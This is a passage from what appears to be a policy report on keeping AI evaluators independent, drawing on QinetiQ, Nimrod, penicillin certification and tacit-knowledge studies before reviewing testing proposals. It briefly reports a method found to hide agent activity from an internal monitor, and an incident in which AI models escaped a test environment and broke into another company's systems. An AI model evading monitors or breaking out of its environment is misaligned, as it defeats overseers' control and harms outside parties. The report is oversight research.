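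The ministry's attempt to depend less on QinetiQ increased the risk of conflicts of interest. The ministry began opening more of its research contracts to competition, which gave it other sources of advice but reduced QinetiQ's guaranteed income. In return, the ministry agreed to lift the ban on QinetiQ manufacturing. QinetiQ could then look for new business in the area where its interests were most likely to conflict with its advice. The Public Accounts Committee warned that conflicts could become more common and more serious.

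### Whether the ministry could judge what it bought

Firewalls protect advice from commercial bias but do not ensure that it is good. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the ministry had written the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly, with QinetiQ as the independent adviser.

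Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated for the government and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He held BAE Systems substantially responsible and gave QinetiQ a share of the blame. The case shows that an adviser who did not make the product can still fail to catch its faults. It does not show that the Compliance Regime failed, because the regime was meant to stop QinetiQ from favouring its own commercial interests, and the main criticisms of the safety case were of incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

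QinetiQ commissioned its own review from Sir Robert Nelson, who looked at how the company could ensure its safety work was independent and effective. It created the post of group safety director on his recommendation (GovCon Wire, 2010).

The ministry's own team should have been another protection. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the team never acted as an "intelligent customer". It put a fairly junior person in charge without proper supervision, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully or otherwise check the work, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

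An intelligent customer is a buyer that knows enough about a subject to specify what it needs, ask suppliers the right questions and recognise poor work. A government that pays others for technical work needs some experts of its own, or it has to take the supplier's word for the quality. If it bought its AI evaluations from private firms, for example, it would need staff who could recognise a badly designed test.

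The ministry had kept about 3,000 people at Dstl partly for this purpose. But a ministry's experts are useful only if the people who sign the contracts consult them and have time to check what they receive. The Nimrod team's failure to read the reports carefully seems to reflect a lack of time, attention or supervision more than a lack of scientists in the ministry. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts. The part of his review in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13* describes how pressure on the Nimrod fleet grew between 1998 and 2006 as resources fell and the ministry set severe financial targets. The sale of QinetiQ was therefore at most one of several causes.

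The ministry's record as a buyer of research and testing was also mixed. Before the flotation, it studied its dependence on QinetiQ and set up a group to monitor it. Yet in 2007 it was not tracking how much of its research budget went to the company. It had also not finished developing measures of what the research achieved, so the National Audit Office could not tell whether privatisation had brought lower prices or better service. During the sale itself, the ministry had scientists who understood the test ranges, but the auditors thought the ministry did not fully understand what the contract to run them was worth.

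### The National Physical Laboratory

The government took a more reversible approach with the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. In 1995 it hired Serco, a company that runs public services, to operate the laboratory, but kept ownership. Serco later tried to buy into QinetiQ, and was the only bidder that was not a private equity firm or part of a group led by one. The ministry rejected Serco early, partly because it feared that a company from the industry would threaten the independence of QinetiQ's advice.

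Serco ran the National Physical Laboratory until the end of 2014, when the government took over the operating company. Ministers had announced in 2012 that they wanted a closer partnership with universities to strengthen the laboratory's research and its work with business, and they chose Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. The reasons they gave did not include any loss of independence or accuracy under Serco.

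The government could make this change when a contract ended, without buying back a business from shareholders. The staff already worked for the operating company, so they stayed with it when it became publicly owned. If the Ministry of Defence wanted to run its own test ranges again, it would have to persuade QinetiQ's specialists to return or train new ones.

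## Penicillin: a government process handed to manufacturers

During the Second World War, scientists at the US Department of Agriculture worked out how to grow penicillin in bulk, and companies such as Merck, Pfizer and Squibb built an industry on their methods. The government passed on the process but kept the laboratory that had developed it. By contrast, when the British government sold its building laboratory and most of its defence research, the staff went with them. Until 1982, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested what the penicillin companies made.

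### How the Peoria laboratory raised the yield

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928, when he noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it in a dish. The mould made very little of the drug, which broke down easily. A team at Oxford University under Howard Florey grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In February 1941 they had enough to treat Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days, but died after the supply ran out (American Chemical Society, *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*).

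British factories were busy with the war, so that summer Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States for help. Their contacts there led them to the Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. *A History of Carbohydrate Research at the USDA Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois*, by Côté and Finkenstadt, describes it as one of four laboratories that Congress ordered in a 1938 farm law. Its job was to find new uses for American crops, and its staff were experts in fermentation, not medicine.

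Andrew Moyer, who studied how moulds feed, first replaced the sucrose in Oxford's growth medium with lactose. He then added corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling corn. The laboratory had been looking for a use for the liquor and tried it in almost all of its fermentation work. By 26 November 1941, Moyer and Heatley had raised the yield tenfold, according to the department's Agricultural Research Service. The laboratory later raised the yield further by adding chemicals that the mould could build into penicillin.

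The Oxford team had grown its mould on the surface of the liquid, which wasted most of the space in each vessel. In deep-tank fermentation, the mould grows all through a large tank while machinery stirs the mixture and blows air into it. The Oxford strain made only traces of penicillin under these conditions, so Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria tested other strains until they found one that did better. People sent in soil samples from around the world, but the most productive strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market. Researchers elsewhere used X-rays and then ultraviolet light to produce mutants that yielded even more.

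### How the process reached the companies

Several American firms had looked at Fleming's mould before the war, but none kept developing it (Roswell Quinn, quoted in Maliha 2018, a history of American antibiotic law). Florey visited drug companies in 1941 and came away disappointed. His friend Alfred Newton Richards had more influence, because he chaired the medical committee of the government's wartime research agency. Richards told Merck, Squibb, Lilly and Pfizer that making penicillin would serve the national interest and that federal support might follow.

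The decisive meeting took place in New York ten days after Pearl Harbor. Robert Coghill, the head of fermentation at Peoria, told company leaders about the results with corn-steep liquor. George Merck had doubted that anyone could make enough penicillin at the existing yields, but he now said that industry would do it if his company's laboratories could confirm Coghill's figures. The companies agreed to do their own research and keep Richards's committee informed. The committee could share a company's results with the others if that served the public interest and the company gave permission.

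Heatley passed on much of the practical knowledge in person. He stayed in Peoria to teach the staff what the Oxford team had learned, then spent several months at Merck, where he introduced Oxford's method of measuring the strength of penicillin. Other companies soon adopted the method.

In 1943 the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, took over the expansion of penicillin production. It considered more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them priority for building materials. The government also made companies license their penicillin patents to it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*. After the war an international agreement divided the patent rights among the firms, but the American and British governments kept free licences.

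Manufacturers still had to solve problems that had not arisen at a smaller scale. Corn-steep liquor foamed badly when they bubbled air through it, until Squibb found an additive that prevented this. Large tanks needed new ways of cooling and stirring. Purification could destroy up to two-thirds of the penicillin. Pfizer had an advantage because it had used fermentation to make citric acid for about 20 years. On 1 March 1944 it opened the first large deep-tank plant, with 14 tanks in a former ice factory in Brooklyn, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* (2020).

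### Output and prices

American companies made 21 billion units of penicillin in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945, a more than 320-fold increase in two years. A unit is a fixed amount of bacteria-killing activity. Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that factories made 250 times as much in May 1944 as a year earlier. In March 1945 the government lifted its restrictions, and pharmacies began to sell the drug. By 1949 annual output had reached 133,229 billion units.

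The price of penicillin fell from $20 per 100,000 units in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949. In late 1955 the Army was paying less than two cents, according to *Certification of Antibiotics*, an article by Welch, the head of the FDA's antibiotics division.

Better methods explain much of this fall, but competition also mattered. During the war 20 American manufacturers made nearly all the world's penicillin and could sell everything they produced. Once supply caught up, they had to compete on price, and by 1956 only nine remained. Welch's figures show how fast the price fell after competition became intense in 1951:

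1951: $137 million ÷ 636,000 pounds ≈ $215 a pound

1953: $58 million ÷ 756,000 pounds ≈ $77 a pound

If the government had given the process to a single company, production might have grown almost as fast, but that company would have had less reason to cut its price. The public benefited from Peoria's research partly because so many firms received it.

### How the FDA checked each batch

Early penicillin was a brown powder of uneven strength, and its impurities could cause fevers. In September 1943 the armed forces and the War Production Board asked the FDA to test every lot. Six technicians did the work on equipment they had partly improvised. Congress made the system compulsory on 6 July 1945 (U.S. Congress, 1945). After that, no company could lawfully sell a batch across state lines without a certificate unless the FDA had exempted the product.

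A manufacturer first had to show from clinical trials that its product was safe and effective. The FDA then set a standard for the product, and the manufacturer sent in samples from each batch. To measure strength, FDA staff put penicillin on a plate of bacteria and measured the zone where the bacteria did not grow. They injected it into rabbits' ears and took the rabbits' temperatures to check for impurities that caused fever. They also tested whether it was poisonous to mice, and checked that it was sterile and dry enough.

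The manufacturers paid for all this through fees that the FDA set by regulation. In about ten years the FDA examined 150,000 batches of penicillin and other antibiotics, and it rejected more than 1,000 of them or the producer withdrew them. Welch estimated that the batches it examined contained 7 billion daily doses, that 70 million of these were substandard, and that testing cost 0.07 cents a dose. From these figures,

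total cost = 7 billion × $0.0007 ≈ $4.9 million

cost per substandard dose stopped = $4.9 million ÷ 70 million ≈ 7 cents

This was a low cost for drugs used to treat serious infections. It also doesn't count any bad batches that companies avoided making because they knew the FDA would test them.

Welch had run the programme since 1943, so he was not a neutral judge of it. He also held posts at two antibiotics journals, and in 1959 a magazine revealed that they paid him well. Drug companies bought advertising in the journals, which was normal, but they also paid for reprints that sat unused in warehouses. Welch had received about $250,000 over several years. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed his division's decisions and found no favouritism. Still, the companies had found a way to pay the man who certified their products, even though a public agency did the testing.

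The FDA had told Congress in 1945 that certification would be temporary, and the drug industry had supported it on that understanding. Certification was introduced mainly because methods of measuring penicillin were still unreliable. But Congress extended the system to streptomycin, a treatment for tuberculosis, in 1947, to three more antibiotics in 1949 and to all antibiotics in 1962. Companies complained in the 1950s that production had become routine and that the FDA was repeating their own tests. The FDA replied that antibiotics were too important to leave unchecked, and that it could not exempt a product until every company making it was reliable.

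There was evidence both for and against FDA batch testing. In 1949, the FDA began exempting certain forms of penicillin, but it ended these exemptions in 1972 after finding that some exempt batches were not sterile. However, *FDA Should Reduce Expensive Antibiotic Testing and Charge Fees* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the FDA had historically rejected fewer than 1% of batches a year. The GAO also warned that a few samples might not represent a whole batch, and thought the FDA had cheaper ways to ensure quality.

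The fees may have kept the programme going longer than necessary. Welch wrote that the FDA returned any surplus to the manufacturers every quarter, but in 1960 federal auditors found that the agency had built up nearly $1 million, which it was saving for new equipment. By 1981 the fees were also paying for work unrelated to certification. Maliha suggests that this income gave the FDA a reason to defend the programme. Dependence on fees seems to have had a different effect at BRE, making it too helpful to manufacturers.

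The FDA exempted antibiotics for the skin in 1980 and all the others in 1982. Congress repealed the law in 1997, and FDA (1998) removed the remaining rules.

### What written instructions leave out

The penicillin companies received a written process and some help from Heatley. Sociologists have studied how much of a difficult skill can be learned from written instructions alone, and the best-known study is about a laser.

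In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people who had a working laser, or by taking on someone who knew how to build one. Four of the 12 links through which the knowledge spread involved a person moving for a long period.

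Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A builder who had only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor on a frame, close to the electrode, and copied the arrangement. The articles did not warn about this because people had not understood that the wire's length mattered.

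Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the curve the equations specified. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly by hand, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that talking to other laboratories could have saved the first one perhaps six months and £2,000.

Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins did not claim that building the laser from articles was impossible. Some authors also deliberately held information back. University laboratories saw each other as competitors, and one scientist admitted that he told visitors the truth but "not the whole truth". The most helpful British laboratory was a government laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead that it had little to lose by teaching the others. AISI similarly has little to lose by helping developers,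 since it has no model of its own to sell.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have spent enormous sums on copying them. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie describes how badly physicists underestimated the work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, thought designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were purifying plutonium, which the original plan had not included, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

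The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. But Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb.

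MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these could not replace human judgement. The country had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as they retired. The two researchers argue that such skill can die out if nobody practises it, and that a later generation would then have to reinvent much of it. They accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

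Tacit knowledge matters in measurement as well as in construction. In later fieldwork among experimental scientists, Collins (2001) attributed at least part of a delay in certain measurements to tacit knowledge. Measurement is closer than construction to what AI testers do, although measuring a model is very different from measuring what those scientists studied.

### How test expertise differs from penicillin

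A working penicillin plant could make another dose for a few cents without taking anything away from the Peoria laboratory. Adding a skilled tester is much harder because someone has to train each one. If the skill resembles laser building, newcomers have to learn much of it by working beside a person who already has it. A developer can avoid this delay by hiring a tester whom AISI has trained, but AISI then has to train a replacement, and it may have only one or two people who know a particular kind of attack well.

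Penicillin also had many buyers, including armies, hospitals and pharmacies. They could choose among competing manufacturers, which lowered the drug's price and passed much of the saving on to patients. A tester usually works for one employer at a time, and few companies build the most advanced AI models. Competition among these developers raises testers' pay, which makes it harder for a public body to keep them. When a tester moves to a developer, the public gains only if the developer uses the tester's skill to make its models safer.

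The FDA could check penicillin without knowing how a company had made it or trusting the company. If the clear zone on the plate was too small, the batch was too weak, and another laboratory could repeat the test on the same batch. An AI tester who finds a dangerous ability can sometimes prove it in a similar way, by showing the model using it. A reassuring result is much harder to check, because the model may be harmless or the tester may not have tried the right approach. Most outsiders cannot repeat the test and have to rely on the tester's judgement, so they need to know whether the tester was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

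This difference was smaller in the early years of penicillin. In the 1940s John L. Smith of Pfizer called the method of measuring it "unsatisfactory", and Congress created certification largely because of such doubts. The methods then improved until the industry considered them routine. AI evaluations may also become more reliable, but they have to keep up with models that become more capable every few months, a problem chemists did not have with penicillin.

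The two cases differ most in what the government can safely disclose. Corn-steep liquor feeds the mould equally well when every competitor knows about it. The test for penicillin was also safe to share. Two Peoria scientists published their methods of measuring the drug in *Penicillin* (Schmidt and Moyer, 1944), and a company that had read the article still had to make strong penicillin to pass. The US government could therefore give manufacturers both the process and the test without weakening its own checks. AISI cannot share its held-back tests in the same way, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

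The penicillin process also stayed useful for a long time. Most British companies switched to deep tanks after the war, several years after the Americans developed them. The FDA's tests hardly changed either, and in 1968 its staff were still measuring clear zones and taking rabbits' temperatures. AI tests go out of date much sooner, as AISI's Zero Energy network did. Peoria could have stopped work on penicillin in 1945 and left manufacturers with a process that would serve them for years, but if AISI stopped inventing tests, its existing ones would soon be of little use for assessing new models. People who can design the next test are therefore more valuable to AISI than any test it already has, and a developer that hires them gets that ability as well as their knowledge of old tests.

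### Skill in penicillin and software in testing

These differences overstate the contrast, because making penicillin took plenty of tacit skill. Smith called the mould "as temperamental as an opera singer". The Peoria laboratory needed Heatley's help to start, and Pfizer drew on its long experience with citric acid.

Spreading production after the war also took more than written instructions. In 1946 the United Nations' relief agency offered complete penicillin plants to Belarus, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Ukraine and Yugoslavia, and specialists from these countries trained in Canada. Lotysz writes in *Think before You Ban* that the plants could not start production because the US government withheld some of the key equipment. The specialists' training may have been good enough. Lee (2018) argues that local knowledge from before and during the war contributed to Japan's new penicillin industry.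 Dutch researchers developed their own production methods and were selling penicillin by 1946, according to Gaynes (2017) in *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Skilled people could therefore make penicillin without the American process, which was of limited use without such people.

But only the manufacturers needed this skill. A doctor could inject penicillin without knowing anything about fermentation. Users of the TEA laser also began to have less need to know how to build it when Canadian firms started selling finished models, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

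Some AI testing already works this way. Inspect costs almost nothing to copy, so it spreads more easily than penicillin, whose makers each had to build a plant. Petri also automates part of a skilled tester's work. If software takes over more of this work, developers will have less need to hire AISI's staff, and AISI will lose less when staff leave.

The nuclear cases give reason to doubt that this will happen completely. Weapons designers still needed judgement after putting much of their knowledge into software, and Iraq needed time to learn how to use the equipment it bought for its nuclear programme. A developer can install Inspect in minutes, but its staff still have to decide what to test for and whether to believe a low score.

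## Proposals for keeping AI testers independent

In most places, the company that builds an AI model also decides how to test it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 relevant provisions, of which 90 let companies assess themselves and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Developers also decide who else may examine their models, and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model on their own risk losing access or facing legal threats.

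Several proposals would take some of these decisions away from developers. They differ mainly in who chooses the tester, who pays, who sees the model, who publishes the result and who may hire the testers afterwards.

### Dividing the work between public and private testers

The case for public testers draws on how governments oversee other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, most of them American. Public bodies did more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to check. In aviation, officials help write the rules, gather the evidence and judge it. Radio equipment is less dangerous, so private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

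Stein and colleagues would give public bodies the AI tests that involve national security or need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could run standard sets of questions through the model's ordinary interface and check how a company manages its risks.

This division of work is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues compared who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure whether it succeeds.

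They also estimated how many people a public body would need in a country with an AI industry the size of America's, which they put at $25 billion a year. Staffing at the same rate as in aviation would require 600 to 900 people, and at the same rate as in medical devices, 100 to 200. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. These are rough figures from 2024, but AISI, with about 100 technical staff, is at the bottom of the lower range, and the American centre is well below it.

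In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues applied similar reasoning to writing the tests. A public body can write a test itself, write it with contractors, pay an outside group to write it, or leave it to the developer. For example, a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may need classified information and deep access to the model, so they would have a public body write it. A study of how much a model helps people with unclassified biology needs expert knowledge but little secret information. They would have governments fund several outside groups to develop it, and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify.

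The paper also suggests that a public body could negotiate access to models on behalf of outside testers. The testers would then depend less on contracts with developers, and the public body would see the terms. Funding several groups would also help testing continue if a public body lost its budget. Some of the paper's contributors work at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could receive such funding, but their argument has become stronger since they made it because the American centre no longer publishes its findings, and only testers outside the government can make up for the loss.

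A public tester that fails a model has no fees to lose, but it can still lose its access, its staff or its permission to publish. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes to address the loss of access through a treaty that would make audits compulsory above a certain amount of computing power. An international network of public institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a model's development. Testers would no longer depend on developers' consent, but governments would need to agree on much more than they have so far.

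A public tester can also be wrong. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body, independent of industry, that would approve private testers and audit the methods and results of all testers, including the European Union's AI Office. Neither AISI nor the American centre has an outside technical body that does this.

### A common fund that chooses the tester

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies could pay for tests without choosing the tester. Independent verification organisations are licensed experts, from single consultants to large firms, who check whether an AI system meets stated requirements.

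The paper's warning example is the credit-rating market before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This can produce misleading results even if every tester is honest. Suppose there are five testers, and each has a 30% chance of passing a doubtful model, independently of the others. A developer that can try all five and publish only the best result will get at least one pass with a probability of

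1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If someone else assigns a single tester, the probability is 30%.

Under the scheme, a law would require companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, with higher fees for companies whose products need more testing. An oversight body would license testers and review their work, but would not run tests itself. A separately governed fund administrator would choose a tester for each job.

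Testers would bid by submitting a plan that stated the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they needed. The administrator would rule out inadequate plans before comparing prices, so a careless tester could not win by bidding low. A company could object that the chosen tester had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

If a company refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. A tester that still had too little evidence could report that as its finding, so the company could not get a pass by withholding information. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result, and testers would earn nothing extra for finding more faults. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original tester could block.

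The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a short statement of what the tester examined, the overall result and its limits. This would protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but outsiders would have to trust the oversight body to notice if the statement was more favorable than the report.

The scheme would remove the conflict of interest that most damaged BRE's commercial work, because testers would no longer have to please the companies whose products they judge. It would also stop testers from selling advice to those companies. Free advice, like that AISI gave OpenAI, could still make a later verdict awkward.

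Compulsory fees protect a tester from pressure from its clients, but not from politicians. Kalkar and colleagues take the American audit board's fees as a model, yet that board lost most of its members and part of its budget after the SEC's leadership changed. Partly for this reason, they suggest that the body licensing AI testers could sit outside government, but someone would still have to appoint its leaders.

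Another weakness is that few people are qualified to be testers, and many of them share professional circles and ideas about AI risk with developers' staff. A fund administrator could choose among ten firms and find that they all give similar opinions. The paper proposes training and certifying more evaluators and including people from other fields, such as teachers for a test of an AI tutor. It does not propose a waiting period before a tester joins a developer.

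Most of the institutions the scheme needs do not exist yet, including the fund and the bodies that would certify testers. Kalkar and her co-authors, who support the scheme, also have an interest in it, because they belong to organisations that evaluate AI and a law requiring evaluations would presumably bring such organisations more work.

### Testers who work inside the developer

Even a tester the developer didn't choose may see too little. Most outside testers work with a model over the internet before its release and learn almost nothing about how the company uses its models internally. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for putting independent assessors in developers' offices, with much the same access to systems, documents and staff as the company's own risk assessors.

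METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The assessor found that changing one software setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitor probably would not check it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The assessor also found that the system was not monitoring the helper agents that other agents call on, and Anthropic fixed this within a day.

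The second attempt came after OpenAI's internal models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. They could not question the model involved or inspect some of the relevant infrastructure data directly. OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from their report, except for an agreed description of the work.

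Charnock and colleagues want stronger terms than these:

- Assessors would be present continuously, because a company's internal systems change too fast for an occasional visit.
- They would publish a detailed report at least every three months.
- The developer could remove sensitive information but not a finding that was merely embarrassing, and the assessors would state whether any removal affected their conclusions.
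- Serious problems would go to a named senior employee and then, if unresolved, to the company's board. Later agreements could add a route to the government.

These terms would make it much harder for a developer to show testers a tidied-up version of its safeguards or suppress an unwelcome result. But the developer would still invite the testers. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can choose assessors it likes or end it. The paper rules out significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the findings, but does not settle who should pay.

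Assessors who share an office with a company's staff can also become reluctant to criticise people they see every day. Charnock et al. suggest moving assessors between companies and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. But after each move, the new assessor has to learn the company's systems.

The idea spread quickly, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such assessors. Anthropic also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide them. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication had already arisen, and they fear that evaluation will come to mean whatever developers are willing to host.

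The two designs could be combined, because who chooses and pays the tester is a separate matter from what the tester can see. A common fund could assign and pay assessors, who would then work inside the developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar by stationing at least two of its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

### A self-regulator for AI developers

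Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would pay for the body, which would test AI under federal supervision.

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public must join it, and their fees and fines provide most of its income. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. The SEC supervises it by approving its rules, inspecting its work and hearing appeals against its decisions. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

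The body Hassabis proposes would design tests for the most advanced models, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that concern national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

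The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry money would help the body attract skilled staff and pay for computing power, which the American centre struggles to do on $10 million a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the proposal thoughtful, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*.

Large companies sometimes use regulation to burden smaller competitors. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* notes that Hassabis avoids this charge by exempting start-ups and academic models that are not among the most advanced. But the largest companies could still weaken the rules that apply to themselves, and the exemption does nothing to prevent that.

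That danger is greater in AI than in stockbroking because there are so few developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can risk offending any of them. Stein and colleagues estimated the AI market's concentration by assuming six developers, two of which had a quarter of the market each. If fees were proportional to market share, a body funded by those six would lose 25% of its income when one of the two largest left. While membership was voluntary, a developer could leave after a bad result. Compulsory membership would solve this, but Hassabis would make membership compulsory only after the tests had been shown to work, so the body would be weakest while it was setting its standards.

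Federal supervision would help if the supervisor were competent and free to act. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, has its own experts and powers set out in law. The nearest equivalent in AI is the American centre, which currently needs the White House's permission to publish.

The table compares the four main designs.

| | Public testing body | Common fund | Assessors inside the developer | Hassabis's standards body |
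|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The government | The fund administrator | The developer, while the arrangement is voluntary | The standards body |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, possibly with industry fees | Companies, through compulsory fees | Left open, but pay cannot depend on findings | The industry |
| Who sees the model | Public staff, with the developer's consent in Britain and the US | The tester, with an arbitrator for disputes | Assessors, with access similar to that of company staff | The body, federal agencies and national laboratories |
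| Who publishes | The public body, if politicians let it | The public gets a short statement, and the oversight body the full report | The assessors, every three months | Developers would publish technical details of their models |
| Who may later hire the testers | Developers, under civil service rules | Developers | Developers, possibly after a waiting period | Depends on the rules the body adopts |

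### American bills and state laws

Kalkar and colleagues describe two federal proposals that would give the American government a lasting legal role in AI testing, though mostly as a supervisor of private testers. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the centre license private organisations to audit the most advanced models for catastrophic risks twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, and the centre would develop evaluation standards. In October 2026, the first proposal was still a draft and the second had not passed.

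A law would be harder to undo than the voluntary agreements the centre relies on now. But a permanent centre could still publish nothing, so the law would protect the public more if it also required the centre to publish its main findings by a fixed date.

The June draft would also have the centre license testers, although it already runs tests itself. Kalkar and colleagues argue that one body should not do both, because it would be supervising organisations that do the same work. Congress would have to separate the two jobs or accept the possible conflict. The draft would protect licensed testers from lawsuits unless they had committed wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from threatening to sue over a bad result, but it would also protect a tester whose careless work had let a dangerous model through.

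Some states have gone further than Congress. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The auditor must be competent and financially independent, but the developer hires it and so could look for a lenient one. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets testers apply for official recognition but does not require anyone to use them. Connecticut is trying out a scheme with up to five approved testers, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer and makes a favourable verdict more valuable. The June draft would override some state laws on AI.

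Governments also need to act on what independent testers find. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control over a model that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, the government could ignore most warnings from even a completely independent tester.

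### Remedies for staff moves

All of these designs would leave developers able to hire the testers. Higher public pay is the most obvious remedy, but it cannot close the gap. For 50 testers at the top of AISI's pay scale, matching the $2 million a year (about £1,487,000) that some staff turned down would cost an extra

50 × (£1,487,000 − £145,000) ≈ £67 million a year

which is slightly more than AISI's whole budget. A smaller rise might still be worthwhile. An extra £50,000 each would cost £2.5 million, or less than 4% of the budget. It would not win a bidding war with OpenAI, but it might keep people who like the work and have a mortgage to pay.

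Cooling-off periods make moving to a developer less attractive without raising anyone's pay. Charnock and colleagues suggest limits on AI assessors who want to join the developer they assessed or one of its competitors. They cite American bank supervision, in which certain senior examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

A ban on joining the assessed developer reduces testers' temptation to be lenient, and a ban on joining its competitors protects the developer's secrets. Both bans make sense for someone who has worked inside a single company, but AISI's testers examine models from most of the leading developers, so the two together would keep them out of nearly the whole industry for a year.

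Disclosure and recusal cost less. Testers would declare any financial, professional or personal ties to a developer, and their managers could keep them off work that involved it. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or a close relative owned shares in it. Share ownership is easier to check than whether a tester hopes for a job at the company. A testing body could require staff to report job talks as soon as they begin, and move them to other work that day, but this would come too late if a tester had already been lenient for months in the hope of an offer. Recusal is also difficult in a small team. If only two people understand a type of attack and one is recused, nobody can check the other's work.

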